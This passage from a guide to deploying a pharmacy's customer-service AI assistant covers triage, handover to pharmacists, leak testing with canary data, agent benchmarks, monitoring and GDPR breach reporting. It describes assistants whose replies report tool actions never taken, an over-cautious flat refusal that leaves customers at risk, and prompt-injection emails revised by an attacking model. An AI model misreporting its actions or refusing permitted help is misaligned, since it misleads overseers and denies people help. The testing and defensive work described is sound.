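A disclaimer can tell customers that they are talking to software, which most of the chatbot laws enacted in 2026 require. It may also help a company argue that relying on an answer was unreasonable. *Moffatt* leaves open how far this argument would go, but it is not encouraging, because Air Canada lost even though its chatbot's incorrect reply linked to the correct rule.

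New York City relied heavily on disclaimers for its business chatbot. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) quotes a city spokesperson as saying that the site encouraged users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as professional advice. The chatbot is of little use to business owners if they have to check every answer, but they may break the law if they don't.

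Some lawmakers want to limit the legal value of such notices. The New York bill would require a company to give conspicuous notice that its chatbot is AI, but the notice would not remove the company's liability, according to the law firm Dechert. The California Legislature's analysis of Assembly Bill 489 quotes the psychologist Celeste Kidd, who doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI is enough to prevent harm, because chatbots give a lasting illusion of reliability. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but MyCity kept giving wrong answers, which is a practical reason not to depend on warnings.

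A disclaimer is most useful when it gives a specific fact that the customer can act on. A customer who reads "I can't see medicines that you bought elsewhere" knows to mention those medicines to the pharmacist. "This assistant may make mistakes" is too general to help with any particular answer.

### Sorting the pharmacy's questions

The pharmacy's assistant should check each message in this order:

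1. Does the conversation suggest urgent danger, such as an overdose, trouble breathing or thoughts of suicide? If so, the assistant displays a short reply that a clinician has approved, with the emergency number, and alerts a member of staff.
2. Is the customer asking for personal advice? If so, the assistant offers a pharmacist.
3. Is the question about the pharmacy's terms or about an order? The assistant shows approved text or the result of an order look-up.
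4. Is it a general question that approved text answers? The assistant shows that text and its source. Otherwise it says that it can't answer and offers a person.

The check for danger has to come before any topic filter, or the assistant might reject "I've taken the whole box" as unrelated to an order. The check for personal advice comes before the approved text because a correct passage from a leaflet could sound like permission to a customer whose illness makes the medicine unsafe.

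A message that fits several of these steps, like the complaint about warm insulin, needs an answer to each part.

Every approved text needs an owner, a source and a date for its next review. The model can help choose the text, but code should display it unchanged. If the model rewrites "Ask a pharmacist before taking this with other medicines" as "This is usually fine with other medicines", the user reads advice that nobody approved.

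Danger is hard to detect because people often describe it indirectly. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a user who told the chatbot Tessa that they hated their appearance, that their family did not like them and that they had no friends. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The user's message contains no word like "suicide" or "emergency", so a keyword filter would probably have missed it.

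### How NatWest's assistant hands customers over

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the British bank NatWest built for customers reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. NatWest limited it to asking questions, summarising the facts and sorting the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right team can take over. The "inconclusive" option matters because without it the model would have to guess.

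The model's instructions set out its role, its manner, the order of its questions and what it must not do. A separate model checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. If it finds one, it directs the customer to a more suitable route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. The model that asks about payments therefore does not also have to check when to stop.

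The team built simulated customers from old telephone transcripts and case records and ran about 3,000 cases. Classification accuracy improved by 20.0% to 30.6% over the bank's older telephone menu system, depending on the model. When the bank's experts played the customers, the improvement was 16.0%. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, since the simulated customers drew on the same records that supplied the correct answers.

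The assistant's precision and recall for handovers both exceeded 90% (recall here is the share of necessary handovers that it made). Atreya and colleagues measured these with set trigger phrases, and a frightened customer may not use any of them. They call the assistant deployed, but all these results come from tests, not live customers.

If 20 messages a week to the pharmacy signalled urgent danger, even a detector with 90% recall would miss about two a week, or about 100 a year. The chat window should therefore always show the emergency number and a button for reaching a person, so that people can get help even when the detector fails.

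The study also used a language model to grade conversations. The model agreed with human graders 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, which is not far above chance for yes-or-no grades. The pharmacy should therefore have people read a sample of the conversations with distressed customers.

NatWest's filters block messages that are not in English, which may be sensible for a bank that has tested only in English. But someone who reports an overdose to the pharmacy's assistant in Polish needs help, so the assistant could answer messages in unsupported languages with the emergency number and a way to reach staff.

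A handover also has to work for the customer. The pharmacist should receive the conversation, so that Anna doesn't have to repeat herself, and code should supply the expected waiting time. The assistant should not promise a call from a pharmacist until code has booked it. If no pharmacist is on duty, the assistant should say when one will be and where to get help sooner.

### Three replies about ibuprofen

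Anna's original message was, "Where is my order, and can I take it with ibuprofen?" The pharmacy's assistant could answer it in these ways.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Poor | Your parcel left the warehouse yesterday. Yes, ibuprofen is fine with your tablets. Take it with food and you shouldn't have any problems. |
| Over-cautious | I am an AI assistant and cannot discuss medicines. Please consult a healthcare professional. |
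| Sound | Your parcel left the warehouse yesterday and should arrive tomorrow. I'm an automated assistant, so I can't tell you whether ibuprofen is safe with your tablets. Some medicines don't mix with it, so please check with our pharmacist before you take any. I can connect you now, and the wait is about four minutes. If you have already taken both and feel unwell, call 111, or 999 if you have trouble breathing. |

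The first reply might be correct, but the assistant has no information about what else Anna takes or whether she has had a stomach ulcer. The reply also gives her no reason to ask anyone who could find out.

The second reply contains nothing false, but it ignores the parcel and leaves Anna to find a professional herself, even though the pharmacy employs one. She may guess instead, or ask a general chatbot that doesn't have her records.

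In the sound reply, code supplies the delivery date and the waiting time, and a pharmacist has approved the rest. The wording makes clear that Anna should hold off only on the ibuprofen. A vaguer warning, such as "do not take these together", could lead her to skip her prescribed tablets, which would be dangerous if, for example, they prevent seizures.

### When refusing does more harm than answering

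Suppose 1,000 customers a month ask whether they can take ibuprofen, and 50 of them use another medicine that makes ibuprofen risky. If the assistant answers by itself and recognises 90% of the risky combinations, it wrongly reassures 5 customers. If it refuses to answer and 40% of customers then take ibuprofen without asking anyone, 20 of the 50 are at risk.

With a handover, suppose that 10% of customers leave before the pharmacist replies and that 40% of those take ibuprofen anyway. If the pharmacist recognises every risky combination, the number at risk is

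50 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 2.

On these invented figures, the flat refusal is the most dangerous of the three policies, even though the assistant never says anything wrong. It also leaves many of the other 950 customers in pain needlessly. A company may still prefer it, because a wrong answer is the company's own statement, while nobody is likely to trace a refused customer's mistake back to the chatbot.

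Whether a handover is better depends on how many customers wait for the pharmacist. If more than 25% leave before the pharmacist replies, more than 5 are at risk, and the handover does worse than the model answering alone. If no pharmacist is available at night and customers get no other help, a handover has the same result as a refusal. The pharmacy can measure how many people leave the queue, and shortening the wait may protect more customers than adding another instruction to the system prompt.

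## Testing before release and monitoring in use

The comparison of the three ibuprofen policies used invented figures. To get real ones, the pharmacy has to test the assistant before release and record what happens once customers use it.

### Testing the whole application

The tests should run on a complete copy of the pharmacy's application, because a model's benchmark scores don't measure whether the pharmacy's own search filter works. The copy should have the login, prompts, permissions, tools and filters that customers will use, but with a test database and imaginary money.

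Developers can test for leaks by putting a different invented patient in each place that holds personal data, such as the customer records, the stored conversations and the pharmacists' notes. Each invented patient has a name and a medicine that exist nowhere else, so if either appears in another customer's conversation, data has leaked, even if the model paraphrased the rest of the record. The check should cover the model's context as well as its replies, because the model may leave a passage out of its replies in one conversation and repeat it in the next.

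Planted data of this kind, often called *canary tokens*, can also reveal leaks at a supplier. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing fake passwords, access keys and web addresses, and watched for attempts to use the fake data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts, and providers that ignored the setting telling them not to keep data. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of the three knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. Canary tokens reveal a theft only when someone tries to use them, so they would not detect an intruder who reads a patient's notes and does nothing with them.

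Developers should also log in as one test customer and ask for another's data by name, by order number and through ordinary questions that fit both customers' orders. For each probe, they should check that the assistant returns the customer's own order when asked, because an assistant with a broken search would also leak nothing. Repeating the probes with the permission filter turned off in the test copy is a useful check on the probes themselves. Unfiltered searches leaked on nearly every probe in the cross-tenant experiment, so if the pharmacy's probes still expose no data, the probes are probably faulty.

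An assistant's reply is poor evidence that it used a tool correctly, because replies sometimes describe actions the agent never took. The test should compare the database before and after the conversation. If Anna asks for a refund on one parcel, there should be exactly one new refund, for the right order and amount, and no unrelated row should have changed. Developers should also check the list of tool calls, since an assistant can reach the right result by luck, for instance by refunding a lost parcel without looking at the courier's record.

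Tests for off-topic and advice questions need conversations of several turns because one off-topic answer can lead to more, as happened in OffTopicEval. In one script, a customer might ask about a late parcel, then about how to store the tablets, and finally mention kidney disease and ask about a dose. Before running the test, the developers should write down the point at which the application should stop answering and hand the conversation over.

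### A measure of usefulness for every measure of harm

An assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harm, so each measure of harm needs a measure of usefulness beside it.

| Failure | Measure of harm | Measure of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data reaches the wrong person | Share of cross-account probes that bring another customer's data into the context or reply | Share of questions about the customer's own orders answered correctly |
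| A tool does something harmful | Share of runs that end with a wrong or unauthorised change | Share of runs that end with the requested change and no other |
| The assistant answers off topic | Share of off-topic messages answered | Share of in-scope messages answered |
| The assistant gives personal advice | Share of advice questions it answers itself | Share of those customers who reach a pharmacist |
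| The assistant misses an emergency | Share of urgent messages that get no emergency reply | Share of ordinary messages that don't trigger one |

The pharmacy should choose acceptable values before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the assistant scored. Even one leak of one customer's data to another should stop a release, but the release can still go ahead if the assistant answered a few requests for poems.

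### What 300 clean probes show

Suppose the developers run 300 independent probes and find no leak. If each probe has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099.

The true rate could therefore still be just under 1%. If the pharmacy's 10,000 daily conversations carried the same risk as the probes, a rate that high would mean about 100 leaks a day. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean probes, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean probes and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

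Probes that repeat similar questions provide less evidence than the same number of distinct probes. If the 300 probes are 10 questions with 30 small variations each, and the variations of each question always succeed or fail together, the developers have only 10 independent results, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 26%. Developers who repair a leak also need some new probes to test the repair, because they fitted it to the old ones.

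No practical number of test conversations can show that a model will almost never leak personal data. The pharmacy has better evidence for a permission filter, because developers can read the code and see that it adds the customer's account number to every query. The probes then only have to show that every search goes through the filter.

The calculation also holds only if future messages resemble the probes. An adaptive attacker's messages do not, because the attacker changes each attempt in response to the last one. If one wording in 100,000 defeats the assistant, a test of 300 random wordings has a 99.7% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every conversation and succeed nearly every time. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, emails that almost never worked as first written nearly always worked once an attacking model could revise them.

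The pharmacy should therefore also give skilled testers time to attack the assistant and revise their attempts based on its replies. Their report should state how many attempts they made and what they knew about the system. If they fail, the pharmacy learns that the assistant withstood that much effort, which is useful but doesn't measure how often it leaks data.

### Succeeding eight times in a row

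A high average can hide unreliable behaviour. If an assistant does a task correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times running is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it for one task, a tester runs the task *n* times, counts the *c* successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain no failure:

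C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Ten runs with one failure give a pass^8 of 9 ÷ 45, or 20%. Estimates for single tasks are very rough, so only the average over many tasks is worth reporting.

Two assistants with the same 90% average success rate can need different fixes. If every task succeeds 90% of the time, pass^8, the average chance that a task succeeds in all eight of eight attempts, is 43%. If 90% of tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, pass^8 is 90%, and the developers know which tasks to fix.

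Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CAST* of how a single-run score can mislead. They tested Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, on simulated airline tasks with several set-ups. One set-up completed 29.6% of tasks in a single run and another completed 43.0%, but the rates for completing a task four times in a row were almost the same, at 15.2% and 16.0%.

### The tau-bench tests

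Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, built τ-bench to test such agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent gets the shop's or airline's rules and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. Each task has only one correct final state of the database, and the agent passes if it reaches that state and its replies contain any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund.

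GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its chance of completing the same task in all of eight runs (pass^8) was below 25%. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures. In 55% of them, it gave a tool a wrong value or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it dealt with only part of a request.

The researchers also deleted the company's rules from the prompt. GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. Most of its successes on the shop tasks evidently came from common sense rather than the rules. The pharmacy can try the same with its own prompt. If removing a rule changes no test result, the tests don't show that the assistant follows it.

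Scores have since risen a lot. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a web page of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 first on the shop tasks in August 2026, with 91.9%. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, that would mean a pass^8 of only 51%. Models have more room to improve on harder versions. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added tasks in which the customer also has to operate part of the system, and models did substantially worse on them. Sierra estimates that agents could still gain about 63 percentage points on τ-Banking, a test of knowledge-heavy tasks, so the best agent completed roughly 37%. Sierra's analysis covers models up to about Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may do better.

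Passing τ-bench doesn't prove that the agent followed every rule. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the shop's rules by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. Results are also unreliable if test questions leak into the agent's prompt. Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's prompt included questions from the test. The pharmacy's developers could easily make the same mistake by pasting a failed test into the system prompt as an example and then counting that test as passed.

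### GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's tools return bad data. Its 580 scenarios cover six areas, and 118 of them are in customer service. The tools work normally in 398 scenarios. In the other 182, a tool returns an error, far too much text, incomplete data, an injected instruction, or several matches where the agent expects one, as with the pharmacy's two customers called Anna.

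An agent passes a scenario only if it makes the right tool calls and gives the right answer. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 74.8%. The models date from late 2025, so current ones probably score higher. Longer tasks were harder. Opus scored 82.3% on tasks that needed one round of tool calls and 51.2% on tasks that needed seven.

The most common failure was leaving out a necessary call, such as adding a meeting to a calendar without checking for conflicts. Naik and colleagues associate this failure with stronger models and wrong or repeated calls with weaker ones. Their results don't quite fit that pattern, because GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two lowest-scoring models, left out calls about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro. With either kind of model, the application's code can make the calls that are always required. For example, if every refund requires a check of the courier's record,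 the refund code can run that check.

The researchers also added guardrails that check each proposed tool call and prompt the agent to correct mistakes. With Claude Opus 4.5, these turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios (19.9%) into successes and 2 of 429 successful ones (0.5%) into failures. When the researchers instead added safety instructions to the system prompt, the scores of the three strongest models changed by less than half a point.

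The guardrails would help less with an assistant that seldom fails. If the pharmacy's assistant gets 20 of 1,000 requests wrong, guardrails with the same rates would fix about 4 of those 20 and make about 5 other requests fail. They might still be worth having if the 4 would have been wrong refunds and the 5 were only passed to staff.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the scenarios, graded the results and powered the guardrails, so the model's weaknesses may affect all three. People did review the scenarios, and human graders agreed with the model on 56 of 60 sampled results. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms tested.

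### What simulated customers miss

Simulated customers let a team run thousands of conversations overnight, but they are easier to serve than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulator.

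The people left things out, and about 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a GPT-4o simulator. The simulator was also polite three times as often. A simulator tends to give its name, email address and order number at once, while a person may write only that they need help with a return. Simulators also complained less when the conversation went badly. In a small trial, asking a simulator to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall, though the researchers don't rule out that better prompts could work.

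Automatic scoring also has gaps. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. People can be wrong too, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid. The pharmacy needs the database check to catch wrong refunds and customer ratings to find out whether customers got the help they wanted.

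Even these results come from paid volunteers, mostly English-speaking Americans, who were playing a role and didn't actually need insulin. *τ²-Bench* also notes that its simulator doesn't model the difference between an expert and a customer who doesn't understand the problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For the pharmacy, the tests with people should include older customers, people writing in a second language and people who are upset.

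### What to record and when to raise an alarm

After release, the pharmacy needs enough information to reconstruct a failure. Most of that doesn't require customers' words.

| Event | Record | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrives | Time, account number, conversation number, versions of the model and system prompt | The text, which belongs in a separate store |
| The assistant searches | Identifier and owner of each passage found | The passages themselves |
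| The model requests a tool call | Function, order number, amount, whether code allowed it, what changed | Access tokens and passwords |
| Somebody approves an action | Who, when, and exactly which action | |
| A guardrail or handover triggers | The reason, the waiting time, whether the customer stayed | |
| An employee opens the logs | Who, when, and which conversations | |

Staff should be alerted at once if a canary appears in a customer's conversation or a search returns another person's record, because neither should ever happen. Other events need attention only when they become more common, for example if refunds reach £1,500 in a day or blocked tool calls triple within an hour. An alert that goes off every day for harmless reasons needs a new threshold, or staff will stop reading it.

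Automatic alerts miss problems that nobody thought of, so employees should also read a random sample of conversations. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, reading 100 a week gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one case that week, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance.

### Testing again after a change

The developers should repeat the tests whenever the model, system prompt, tools, search index or guardrails change. A supplier can change a rented model or chatbot platform without the pharmacy doing anything, as happened with Tessa. The pharmacy should use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and should run a short set of tests every night.

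Small test sets can't reliably detect small declines. Suppose an assistant passes 90 of 100 runs before a change and 85 of 100 after it. The standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so the 5-point drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs each time, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the same drop would be hard to dismiss as chance.

After testing, a new version can go to a small share of customers while the old one stays available as a fallback. Every failure in use should become a new test, with invented names in place of the customer's.

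### Logs that leak

Logs can themselves cause a serious leak because they hold thousands of customers' messages in one place. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported on 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to models from several companies. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes how researchers found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in cloud storage that anyone could open. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses.

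The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had taken the files. The data went offline after they contacted the company. The exposure came from storage that should have been private, not from prompt injection or a clever question.

Some of the logs in 302.ai's storage came from the customer support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. A similar fault affected Chat & Ask AI, an app built on other companies' models. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the app's database service was misconfigured.

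The pharmacy can test for this fault by trying to open its log storage from an outside computer without logging in. It should store conversation text separately from the event records, let few employees read it, and delete it on a schedule. At 10,000 conversations a day, keeping the text for 30 days puts at most 300,000 conversations at risk, compared with 7.3 million if it is kept for two years. The pharmacy also needs to ask each supplier what it stores, although the Dragos experiment shows that the answer may be wrong.

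### When something goes wrong

A response plan is much easier to write before an incident than after an alert shows, for example, that another patient's record has entered Anna's conversation.

1. Staff turn off the record search. The assistant can still answer from the help pages, because the developers gave each function its own switch.
2. They revoke the credentials that the faulty part used, then try the old ones to make sure that they no longer work. Red Canary's *AI infrastructure* recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, which limit what a thief can do before this step.
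3. They copy the logs, settings and software versions to storage that the application cannot change, and suspend the automatic deletion of the relevant conversations. This has to happen before anyone restarts or rebuilds the system.
4. They search the logs for every case in which a passage's owner was not the customer in the conversation. The list shows how many people the fault affected and when it began.
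5. They restore any data that the assistant changed or deleted.
6. They repair the fault, add it to the tests and turn the search back on.

Staff may need to change the order of steps 2 and 3. If a stolen credential is still in use, they should revoke it at once and note the time, even if they lose some evidence. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026), which covers employees who share company data with a public AI app, likewise recommends verifying the exposure, preserving evidence and assessing whether the company must notify anyone.

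Restoring a complete backup also undoes whatever customers did after it was made. If a fault changed 40 delivery addresses on Monday night, restoring the whole database from Monday's backup would erase Tuesday's orders. Staff should instead use the logs to find those 40 changes and reverse only them. The pharmacy must also stop any parcels already on their way to the wrong addresses.

### Notifying the regulator and the patients

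Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, but a pharmacy that has shown one patient's medicines to another patient can rarely rely on this exception. If the breach is likely to pose a high risk to people, Article 34 requires the company to tell them too, without undue delay. The company must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

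The 72-hour reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after the breach happened. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If a customer sends the pharmacy a screenshot of someone else's record at 09:00 on Monday, the pharmacy has clear evidence and the 72 hours end at 09:00 on Thursday. If the customer writes only that the assistant "seems to know about other people", the pharmacy may investigate briefly before the period starts, but it can't delay the deadline by failing to investigate. Under the law, the pharmacy may report what it knows by the deadline and send the remaining details in stages.

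A breach can be a loss or unauthorised change of data as well as a disclosure. An agent that deletes patients' records or changes their addresses may therefore trigger the same duty, even if no stranger sees the data. Bad advice about ibuprofen does not trigger that duty, even if the advice is dangerous.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to breaches likely to pose a high risk. The pharmacy should check which rule is in force when it writes its plan.

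A supplier that processes data for the pharmacy must tell it about a breach without undue delay. In the Board's view, the pharmacy's own time limit for reporting the breach normally starts when the supplier tells it. The three providers in the Dragos experiment could not have warned anyone, because they did not know there was anything to report. The pharmacy's contract should set a fixed time for these warnings, perhaps 24 hours, though the pharmacy may learn of a breach sooner from its canaries.
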